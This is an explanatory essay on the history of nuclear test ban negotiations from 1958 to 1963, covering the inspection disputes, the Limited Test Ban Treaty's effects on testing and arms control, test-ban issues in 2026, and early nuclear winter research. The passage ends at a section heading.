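In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether outsiders could detect a secret test. They studied debris in the air, sound waves, earth tremors and electromagnetic pulses. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide that a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

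The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three rushed through some last tests. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on October 31, 1958. The moratorium that followed had no treaty or inspectors and lasted almost three years.

The technical case for a comprehensive test ban weakened almost immediately. Data from American underground tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than they had assumed. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the numbers. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

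A second problem was the theoretical possibility of hiding a test. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in an enormous cavity. A 100-kiloton test might then register as half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters. McCloy, who would later negotiate the removal of the bombers from Cuba, thought the difficulties of digging it "almost insurmountable." But nobody could refute the theory, and after a briefing in July 1959, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests."

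In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of 50 kilometers, but the Soviet Union refused because it wanted a ban on all tests. In early 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons, which were too small to identify reliably. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that a moratorium cover those smaller tests. The leaders were to settle the moratorium's length and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris that May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on May 1.

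Officials in both countries were pressing to test again. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the moratorium as a success that later failed because of doubts about verification, domestic pressure and each government's wish to win over world opinion. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, Khrushchev resumed testing. "They had spit in our eye three times," Kennedy said after the third Soviet explosion, explaining why he had ordered American underground tests. In October the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

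The Berlin crisis was also a nuclear scare, and it ended a testing moratorium that had held for three years. Anyone who argues that the Cuban missile crisis frightened the leaders into restraint has to explain why the Berlin crisis had the opposite effect.

### Twenty visits or three

No treaty could cover underground tests until the two sides agreed on inspections. The United States wanted the right to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1959, American officials talked of 100 visits a year. By May 1960 they had settled on about 20, a fifth of the tremors above the proposed threshold that they expected to be unable to identify. The table shows how many visits to Soviet territory each side proposed per year.

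| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 15, 1963 | Some, with no number given | None |

An invented example shows why the number of inspections mattered. Suppose 100 unidentified tremors occur in one year and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors visit sites chosen at random and always recognize a test. The chance that three visits all miss is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98, or about 73 percent, so three visits catch at least one test about 27 percent of the time. Seven visits do so about 53 percent of the time, and twenty about 90 percent.

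The result depends heavily on how much the other side cheats. If it carries out a single test, three visits have a 3 percent chance of finding it and twenty have a 20 percent chance. The result also depends on the number of innocent tremors. If better instruments cut the list from 100 tremors to 50 while the ten tests stay on it, three visits have a 50 percent chance of finding a test and seven have an 81 percent chance.

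In July 1962, Project VELA, an American research program on detecting nuclear tests, found that the Soviet Union had fewer small tremors that could be mistaken for tests than earlier estimates had assumed. Washington could therefore ask for fewer on-site inspections without accepting a greater risk of missing a test. The Soviet Union argued that, given the same findings, it need not accept any inspections.

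American leaders did not insist on certainty, either. Eisenhower had wanted only enough inspection to deter cheating. In the example, a government that each year carried out ten secret tests and faced three random visits would have a 62 percent chance of being caught within three years, which might deter a cautious leader. But the example overstates the inspectors' chances. Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation, reported in December 1959 that an on-site inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

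What inspectors could do on each visit therefore mattered as much as the number of visits. James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, told ADST that the Americans asked the Soviets early in 1963 what an inspection would consist of. He thought the administration might persuade the Senate to accept five inspections if inspectors could do whatever they wanted at a site. Kennedy had authorized his negotiators to settle for five. But the Soviets would not discuss what inspectors could do, and they would not accept more than three inspections, a number that Goodby and most of his colleagues expected the Senate to reject.

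### What Khrushchev had to hide

In March 1963, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favored inspection were part of a plan to "introduce spies into the USSR," and that he would not allow a single inspection visit beyond those he had already offered. He had recent reason to worry, because a few months earlier his security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been passing valuable secrets to the Americans and the British. He had also read American motives correctly, since Eisenhower and his advisers had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country.

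In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave a further reason for refusing inspections. If Moscow had let inspectors in, he wrote, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The Soviet Union had so few long-range missiles that it had good reason to keep its enemy unsure of its strength.

This made it hard to settle the inspection dispute by agreeing on a number in between. The Americans saw a fourth and fifth visit as modestly improving the odds of detecting a secret test, while Khrushchev saw each visit as another chance for foreigners to learn what his armed forces lacked. American officials already thought they were well ahead, so secrecy may have protected him less than he hoped, but he could not be sure how much they knew.

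### Nine months from Cuba to Moscow

The missile crisis did move the talks, but the first proposal that followed did not lead to an agreement. On December 19, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it was time to end nuclear tests for good, and offered two or three inspections a year. The Soviets had offered three in 1960 and withdrawn the offer in late 1961, so Khrushchev was returning to an old position, although Goodby remembers the 1962 offer as the first time the Soviets had accepted inspections. Kennedy replied on December 28 that he was encouraged, and that inspection was central to a reliable agreement.

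Part of this progress rested on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat on October 30 that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean denied it, and his interpreter backed him. When the two sides met in New York in January, Khrushchev's representatives expected the Americans to accept his number, while the Americans expected to bargain. The talks failed. Goodby thought Khrushchev felt "burned" by the episode.

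Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again in the spring with a joint message to Khrushchev. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, they wrote that the difference between three inspections and seven "should not be impossible to resolve." Macmillan had been pushing for a ban since the 1950s, and Goodby calls him the unsung hero of the treaty. Whenever Goodby wanted an idea to reach Kennedy, he gave it to the British embassy, which sent it to Macmillan, who passed it on.

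Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, also acted as a private go-between. He met secretly with Khrushchev several times to look for a way past the dispute over numbers, and he influenced the speech that Kennedy gave at American University in Washington on June 10, 1963. Kennedy asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union, and said that both sides had a deep interest "in a just and genuine peace and in halting the arms race," in the text quoted by the State Department. He announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and promised that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same.

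Kennedy made that promise, a small act of restraint, before he had a treaty and without asking for inspections. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt. Goodby thinks the speech reassured Khrushchev, after the confusion over Dean, that Kennedy could speak for the American government. On July 2, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspection as a cover for espionage and called for a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and water.

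He was accepting an idea that Washington had already proposed three times. Eisenhower offered it in 1959, and in September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own instruments. Moscow made a similar proposal that November, but with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests and no inspection, and the West turned it down. Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, drafted the third American offer in the summer of 1962. On August 27 the Western delegations presented it alongside a comprehensive treaty and told the Soviets to choose one. The Soviets rejected both.

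### Ten days in Moscow

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow whom Khrushchev liked, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham. When they met Khrushchev on July 15, he immediately told them that he would not accept any inspections, "even 2 or 3," according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Harriman and Hailsham suggested safeguards against spying, which Khrushchev compared to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. That ended the effort to reach a comprehensive ban, and the negotiators turned to the limited one.

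They still had to settle several questions, none of them about the tests themselves:

- **A non-aggression pact:** Khrushchev wanted one between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The Western governments feared that it would confirm the division of Germany. Two days into the talks, the American embassy worried that Moscow might hold up the test ban to get it, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records. Harriman and Hailsham said that they would have to consult their allies, and the pact ended up as a mention in the closing communiqué.
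- **Withdrawal:** Kennedy needed an exit clause to satisfy the Senate. Washington wanted the right to leave if China began testing, and Moscow had France in mind. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would not have the words "nuclear explosions" in the clause, perhaps because they would seem to point at China. They agreed that a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the subject of the treaty endangered its supreme interests.
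- **Peaceful explosions:** The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to dig canals with nuclear bombs. Khrushchev thought that world opinion would not understand an exception, and the negotiators dropped it.

They initialed the text on July 25. It did not provide for inspections, and each government would rely on national technical means to check the others. Experience suggested that this would work, since American acoustic sensors had detected the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

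### The price of eighty votes

By this stage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, worried Kennedy more than the Soviets did. In April 1963 they argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. If they testified against a treaty, the Senate would probably reject it. On July 9, shortly before Harriman's talks, Kennedy told a small group that the administration would be in "terrible shape" if the Chiefs met, declared even an atmospheric ban a threat, and the news leaked. The John F. Kennedy Library (2007) released a recording of the conversation.

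The Chiefs gave their support in August on four conditions: an "aggressive" program of underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, continued readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better equipment for monitoring other countries. Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's advisers, called this a "high price." The administration had committed itself to a vigorous program of underground testing to secure the limited ban.

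Years of campaigning against fallout had made the treaty popular, and the Senate approved it on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on October 10.

The Chiefs' conditions for supporting the limited ban show how much easier it was to pass than a comprehensive one. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) attributes the repeated failure of comprehensive bans to three obstacles: the weapons laboratories and the military wanted to keep testing, experts disagreed about whether they could detect small underground tests, and many in Congress were hostile. Even if Khrushchev had accepted five inspections, Kennedy would still have had to overcome opposition from the laboratories, the military and many in Congress.

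### What explains the terms, and what explains the date

Fallout and ease of detection could each explain why the treaty left out underground tests. Tests in the open air spread radioactive debris across the world, and that debris makes them easy to detect. Underground tests release no such debris if the rock contains it. Both explanations predict the same treaty, but the talks offer some evidence for separating them. The United States and Britain sought a comprehensive ban until mid-July 1963 and gave it up because of inspection. If fallout had been their only concern, they would have had little reason to spend five years arguing about underground tests. So the difficulty of verification kept underground tests out of the treaty, and the public's fear of fallout made a ban on the other tests worth having.

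Neither explains the date, because both were just as true in 1959. American willingness doesn't explain it either, since the United States had been offering a limited ban for four years. It had selfish reasons for doing so. In 1962 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that a comprehensive ban would probably favor the United States, which was already ahead in compact, powerful warheads. He also advised that under a ban limited to the atmosphere, the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. To explain the date, we need to know why Khrushchev rejected a limited ban in August 1962, kept rejecting it until late spring 1963, and then accepted it in July.

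The quarrel with China fits that timing best. While Harriman was in Moscow, Soviet and Chinese delegations were also holding bitter talks there. On July 18 Harriman cabled that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation is his battle with ChiComs" (the Chinese communists), in a passage quoted by the State Department. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing. A few days later, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account when China exploded its first bomb. Neither account is firm evidence of Soviet motives, since Harriman was inferring them and Gromyko's wife was making conversation at a party.

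Kennedy cared about China for a different reason, the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said he could imagine a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them, and called it the greatest possible danger. His advisers hoped that a test ban would put pressure on China, and they even considered joint military action with Moscow against China's nuclear program. When Harriman raised the subject of China, Khrushchev was unresponsive and argued that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had the bomb. McNamara had told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would do less than a comprehensive one to stop the spread of weapons, since a country developing its first bomb could test underground. Burr and Montford quote the view of some of Kennedy's advisers that the ban was "worth a try."

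Soviet leaders worried more about West Germany. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954 as a condition of joining NATO. But the United States was now promoting the Multilateral Force, which *The Long Shadow of the Past* describes as a nuclear fleet with crews from several NATO countries that would have given West Germany a limited say over Western weapons. Washington presented this as a safe way to satisfy German ambitions, but Moscow saw it as a step toward a German bomb. A test ban that West Germany signed would be another obstacle to that bomb. This motive also predated the crisis, and the treaty did not remove the fear behind it. According to CNA, Washington and Moscow did not settle nuclear sharing in NATO until 1964–1966.

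### What the crisis changed

The best evidence that Cuba mattered on the Soviet side is Khrushchev's letter of December 1962. He had refused all inspections for a year, but less than two months after the crisis he offered to let foreigners in, although he attributed the change to what he thought Dean had promised. On the American side, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, as recalling that after Cuba the president was "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known." Seaborg knew Kennedy well, but he was speaking with hindsight. Goodby, who also saw the process from the inside, thought that Kennedy's commitment came at first from his wish to cooperate with Macmillan, though he saw "a lot" in the idea that coming close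 to nuclear war had changed both leaders.

But fear alone does not explain the treaty. Khrushchev was frightened by the crisis and still spent half a year rejecting the limited ban he later signed. He could have accepted the August draft in November. The crisis seems to have persuaded both leaders to make another serious attempt at a comprehensive ban. When that attempt failed over inspection, as earlier ones had, they already had a finished draft of a limited ban, and by then Khrushchev's break with China had given him a further reason to sign it.

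The explanations also overlap. Chinese critics mocked Khrushchev for retreating from Cuba and called the United States a paper tiger. The crisis therefore deepened his quarrel with China, and that quarrel made a treaty with Washington more attractive to him. A historian who attributes the treaty to the quarrel is indirectly attributing it partly to the crisis.

Judging by Khrushchev's position in the summer of 1962, a limited ban would probably have come later without the crisis. But the ban is weaker evidence of the crisis's effect than the hotline is, because other causes could also explain the ban. Fear also did not lead to a broader ban. Both leaders said they wanted to end all tests, but even after the most dangerous episode of the Cold War, they couldn't agree on whether to allow three or five inspections a year.

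### Trachtenberg's wider settlement

In *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), a chapter in the history of the Cold War edited by Leffler and Westad, the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes the treaty as part of a larger bargain. In his account, Kennedy's basic aim was an understanding that each superpower would respect the other's most important interests. The United States would accept the Soviet position in Eastern Europe and keep West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. In exchange, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The test ban mattered to this bargain mainly because it restricted West Germany, and Trachtenberg regards it as the one formal part of an otherwise unwritten settlement.

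Kennedy gave Harriman considerable freedom to use the Multilateral Force as a bargaining chip in Moscow. West German officials reacted as if others had struck a bargain without them. Time's *Cold War* reported that summer that they feared the treaty and a non-aggression pact together would raise East Germany's diplomatic standing. Adenauer complained bitterly to McNamara that nobody had consulted him.

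If the two sides were trading a non-nuclear Germany for a secure Berlin, neither wrote it down. At the Moscow talks, Harriman and Hailsham kept the non-aggression pact out of the treaty, and the Soviets were unwilling to extend the pact to cover Western access to Berlin. The two sides were still arguing about German access to nuclear weapons three years later. It seems safer to say that their interests in Germany had begun to converge, and that the treaty made this easier to see.

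Trachtenberg's account implies that the danger of war encouraged the Soviets to push harder when it seemed to frighten only Kennedy, and this point does not depend on the rest of the account. He writes that when Kennedy first hinted at such a settlement, in 1961, the Soviets thought he was making concessions because he was afraid the Berlin crisis would lead to war. They saw this as a reason to keep the crisis going and see what else they could get. By the end of October 1962 Khrushchev had been frightened too, and he had much less reason to think he would gain from another crisis.

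## Did the agreements of 1963 slow the arms race?

By the usual measures, the agreements of 1963 did not slow the arms race. The hotline limited no weapons. The two superpowers set off more nuclear explosions in the decade after the Limited Test Ban Treaty than in the decade before, and the Soviet stockpile grew to about four times its 1962 size. The treaty's clearest success was in public health, because both countries stopped testing in the open air.

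American officials had hoped a test ban would help slow the arms race. During the talks, an administration witness told senators it would be a significant first step, according to the hearing record *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*. The Soviet government did not promise a slowdown. When China criticized the finished treaty, Moscow replied in a statement, quoted during the Senate debate in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, that it was still free to test underground and increase its stockpiles.

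### More tests, but smaller and underground

The table compares the ten years before 1963 with the ten years after. The figures come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

| Tests | United States | Soviet Union | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1962, open air | 180 | 216 | 396 |
| 1953–1962, underground | 88 | 2 | 90 |
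| 1964–1973, open air | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–1973, underground | 389 | 174 | 563 |

The two countries' combined number of tests rose by about 16 percent. American testing increased by almost half, but Soviet testing fell by a fifth, probably because the Soviet Union had almost no experience of testing underground, having done so only twice before the treaty. It conducted nine tests in 1964, compared with 45 by the United States.

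The choice of years affects the comparison. Neither country tested in 1959 or 1960, during the moratorium, which lowers the earlier total. The two then carried out 175 tests in 1962, and never more than 73 in any year after the treaty. So the treaty may have helped to end a surge, but it did not stop testing as the moratorium had. About two-thirds of all the two countries' tests came after 1963.

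The later tests were much smaller. Wikipedia gives a combined yield of 545 megatons for 520 open-air explosions worldwide, and 90 megatons for 1,352 underground. The average yield was therefore about one megaton in the open air and 67 kilotons underground.

### Fallout and deaths

*Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the end of superpower testing in the open air greatly reduced fallout, including strontium-90. Some fallout continued because France and China refused to sign and carried out another 69 open-air tests between them, the last in China in 1980. Burr and Montford write that both countries saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy.

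Nobody knows how many lives the treaty saved. The American government's tentative estimate of more than 11,000 cancer deaths covers only the United States and only the tests of the 1950s. It leaves out 1961 and 1962, when the superpowers carried out about 40 percent of all their open-air tests up to that point. It also measures the harm from tests before the treaty rather than the harm the treaty prevented. Had they kept to their average rate of the previous ten years, the two countries would have set off about 40 bombs a year in the open air. But the United States was already moving its testing underground, with 57 of its 96 tests there in 1962, so open-air testing would probably have declined somewhat even without the treaty.

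### Why underground testing became routine

The United States had known since 1957 that underground testing could work. A 1.7-kiloton test that year showed that the radioactivity would stay below the surface and that instruments could still collect useful data. Underground tests cost more, which had been a reason to avoid them, but the treaty left the laboratories no alternative. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

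Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs also helped protect underground testing, because a later president who cut it would have been breaking a commitment. After the treaty, American tests peaked at 56 in 1968. The laboratories could accept a limited ban on these terms, but a comprehensive ban would have ended their whole testing program.

Underground testing also suited the weapons that came next. The American Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970, carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, small enough to test underground without much difficulty. Even large warheads could be tested underground. In 1971 the United States exploded one of nearly five megatons beneath Amchitka, an island off Alaska.

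Public pressure for a full ban seems to have weakened once the fallout stopped, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Xanthe Hall writes in *30 years later* (2026), a blog post from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, that pressure to end all testing continued. That pressure did not produce a comprehensive treaty for another 33 years. Fallout had given people far from any test site a personal reason to object, which they no longer had when explosions were contained underground.

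### The Soviet build-up

A test ban limits the design of new weapons but does not stop anyone from building more of the existing ones, so the size of the arsenals is a rather unfair measure of the treaty. It is the right measure of general restraint, however, and by that measure the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to general restraint.

| | 1962 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 25,540 | about 26,500 |
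| Soviet warheads | about 3,350 | about 14,500 |
| American intercontinental missile launchers | about 200 | 1,054 |
| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | a few dozen | about 1,600 |

The American warhead total hardly changed over the decade, peaking in 1967 and then falling as the military retired older weapons. The Soviet Union was catching up throughout, which fits the lesson its officials drew from the Cuban missile crisis, although its generals had wanted parity even before then.

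### Leaks that both governments kept quiet

The treaty forbids any explosion, even underground, that causes "radioactive debris to be present" outside the borders of the country responsible, as quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Both superpowers broke this rule when gas and dust escaped through cracks in the ground, which is called venting, and the wind carried the debris abroad.

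The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes the best-known American case, the Baneberry test in Nevada on December 18, 1970. The bomb was hundreds of feet underground, but the explosion opened a crack 315 feet long and sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. Eighty-six workers needed decontamination, and Canadian authorities detected particles that had crossed the border.

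The Soviet Union did this often. In January 1975 American diplomats gave the Soviet embassy a private note about two explosions in 1974 whose debris the United States had collected outside Soviet territory. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy* reproduces the note, in which the United States also said it had complained about 17 other explosions since 1963. SIPRI counts 195 Soviet underground explosions from 1964 to 1974, so about one in ten led to an American complaint. The Soviet government had answered the previous complaint by saying that it was taking the necessary measures.

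Neither government made these cases public. A State Department document published by the National Security Archive refers to a tacit "gentleman's agreement" to keep quiet about venting, partly to avoid criticism of nuclear testing in general. Officials evidently thought news of fallout could still turn people against underground tests.

The United States may also have broken the treaty through NICE DOG, a Pentagon program to monitor French tests over the Pacific and learn from their effects. State Department officials objected in 1972 that this amounted to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

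The treaty survived violations by both sides. Each side detected the other's violations with its own instruments, complained in private and went on observing the main ban. In the simple model of repeated play, by contrast, a country that catches its rival cheating goes back to racing for good. Both sides apparently judged that the leaks were accidents that gave no military advantage, and that an imperfect treaty was better than a public quarrel.

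### How much credit 1963 deserves for 1968 and 1972

The stronger argument for the treaty is that it made later agreements possible. The first was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on July 1, 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race. Its preamble cites the 1963 treaty's aim of ending all nuclear tests.

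For both treaties, Washington and Moscow agreed on a text and then pressed other countries to sign it. West Germany was one of the countries whose signature Moscow most wanted. But the limited test ban had not settled the question of German access to nuclear weapons, and a treaty against their spread had to wait until the superpowers resolved that question around 1966. By then, China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had given both of them another reason to act.

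The limited ban did little by itself to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. McNamara had warned that a new nuclear power could explode its first device underground, and India, which had joined the ban, did so in 1974. Burr reports that in 1978 President Carter's advisers still called a comprehensive ban "a central element" of efforts against proliferation.

In May 1972 the superpowers signed SALT I, the freeze on missile launchers, together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The ABM Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and the limit was later cut to one site per country. Limiting defenses could reduce danger because a country with a good defense might stop the few missiles its rival had left after a surprise attack, and the rival would then want more missiles to get through.

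President Johnson proposed a freeze on missiles in January 1964, less than six months after the test ban treaty was signed in Moscow, and the Soviet Union rejected it. If the precedent of 1963 had been the main cause of later missile limits, we might expect them to have followed quickly. A freeze in 1964 would have made a large American lead permanent and required inspectors, so we can't tell from this failure alone whether the obstacle was inequality or verification.

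A second Soviet refusal helps to separate the effect of difficult verification from the effect of having fewer missiles. In June 1967 McNamara urged Kosygin, the Soviet premier, to limit missile defenses, and Kosygin rejected the idea. Verification had become much easier by then, because both countries had been photographing each other from space for several years and satellites could see large defensive sites. But the Soviet Union was still behind in missiles. It agreed in principle to talks in 1968, as it approached the American total. The talks opened in November 1969, delayed largely by the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia.

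Parity therefore best explains the date of the 1972 agreements. Satellites explain much of their form, since the negotiators limited things that could be counted in satellite photographs, and both agreements prohibited interference with the other side's national technical means of verification. The 1963 treaty had shown that the superpowers could do without inspectors if they limited something detectable from outside. That precedent was useful but probably not decisive.

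If the Soviet Union's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 hastened its build-up, and the build-up led to parity, then the crisis contributed to the 1972 ceilings mainly by first making the arms race worse.

### Limits on testing in 2026

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force and has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A 1974 treaty added a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, but Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that it was still stalled in the Senate during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on September 24, 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

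Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that 188 states have signed the treaty, but it cannot take effect until nine particular states ratify it. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. For now, voluntary moratoriums restrain the major powers. The last Soviet test was in 1990, the last American one in 1992 and the last acknowledged Chinese one in 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Only North Korea is known to have tested in this century, most recently in 2017.

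In late October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that a different department is responsible for nuclear tests, and that some listeners thought Trump meant missile tests. In interviews for *Experts* (Losey, 2025), specialists warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The United States has data from 1,030 tests of its own, compared with China's 45.

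The dispute escalated on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that DiNanno also said China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The alleged method of concealment was decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. Latter had worked out the theory in 1959. According to GMA Network, China's ambassador accused Washington of hype without directly addressing the charge. China has since denied testing.

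Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors would very probably detect any test above one kiloton, but the explosions now in dispute are smaller. Kimball calls the seismic data from that day inconclusive. The comprehensive test ban treaty provides for short-notice inspections, but nobody can demand one until the treaty takes effect.

Both governments that threatened to test in late 2025 have so far held back. In September, AiF (2026) reported that Russia says it is keeping its moratorium. But in November its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that testing could resume somewhere and that Russia would respond, according to Moscow 24 (2026). The United States is trying to improve detection. On September 30, the agency that runs its weapons laboratories set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to help tell small nuclear tests from other events (NNSA,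 2026). The Trump administration is also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

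## What did nuclear winter research find?

Nuclear winter researchers in the early 1980s found that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the Northern Hemisphere for months after a large nuclear war. The cold could destroy harvests even in countries that no bomb had hit. Later work predicted less cooling than the most extreme early forecasts. Scientists now largely agree on how a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere would affect the climate, but still disagree about how much would get there.

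### From a burning city to a failed harvest

A nuclear fireball can ignite material kilometers away, and the blast starts more fires as it wrecks buildings. If the area holds enough fuel and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in air from every side and drives a column of smoke upward. City fires make black, oily smoke. The soot in it, or black carbon, matters most because it absorbs sunlight.

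How long the soot lasts depends on its height. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Above roughly 12 kilometers, in the stratosphere, there is almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay for years. Soot that starts lower down may still reach the stratosphere through what researchers call self-lofting, in which sunlight heats the dark particles and the warmed air around them rises, carrying them up.

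A smoke layer's optical depth measures how much light it blocks. Each unit of depth cuts direct sunlight by a factor of about 2.7, so a depth of 1 lets through 37 percent, a depth of 3 lets through 5 percent, and a depth of 6 lets through almost none. Adding smoke to an already thick layer therefore blocks little additional light.

Land then cools quickly because it stores little heat. According to the U.S. National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), soil has the heat capacity of about one meter of seawater, while the upper ocean has that of nearly 70 meters. Land temperatures therefore respond within a month, while the ocean takes about a decade. Rainfall also drops because less water evaporates from a colder surface.

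Even cooling far too small to freeze the continents would make crops fail. Carl Sagan, a Cornell University astronomer who had taken part in the research, wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that a cooling of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn even if every farm were otherwise intact. He cited the Tambora eruption of 1815, which cooled the world by about 1°C and caused a "year without a summer" in Europe and America.

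The open-air tests that ended in 1963 had shown no sign of these effects, although they released hundreds of megatons. This was because the testers spread them over many years and chose deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

### The first estimates

Before 1982, studies of nuclear war left out the wider effects of smoke. A National Academy of Sciences report of 1975 had considered a war of 10,000 megatons and ignored the fires. Then the Swedish journal *Ambio* invited Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, to contribute to an issue on nuclear war. They estimated that forests burning for two months would put 200 to 400 million metric tons of particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere. According to the National Academies, they expected noon sunlight in summer to fall by a factor of anywhere from 2 to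 150, which covers everything from a dull day to near-darkness. They did not calculate temperatures, as Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*

Five American scientists, including Turco and Toon, added burning cities to the calculation and published the results in *Science* in December 1983. The group, known by its initials as TTAPS, had previously studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars. According to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, Richard Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter".

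They estimated the smoke by multiplying three numbers: the area that burns, the fuel that burns on each square meter, and the fraction of that fuel that rises as smoke. Their baseline war had 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons. In it, 230,000 square kilometers of suburbs burned, consuming 15 kilograms of fuel per square meter, and 3.6 percent of that fuel became smoke, or about 124 million tons. Smoke from city centers, forests and fuel stores brought the total to roughly 225 million tons.

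The group then fed the smoke into a one-dimensional model, which calculates temperatures at different heights in a single column of air. The column represented the whole hemisphere, and the group assumed that smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start. In the baseline war, temperatures on the continents fell by about 35°C, to a low of about −23°C.

The most startling result came from a much smaller war, in which 1,000 bombs totaling 100 megatons burned the centers of 100 cities. The war used less than 1 percent of the superpowers' explosive power but still produced months of freezing temperatures in summer. Part of this result came from the group's assumption that 3.3 percent of the burned material in city centers rose as smoke, three times the baseline figure.

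### What Livermore found in private

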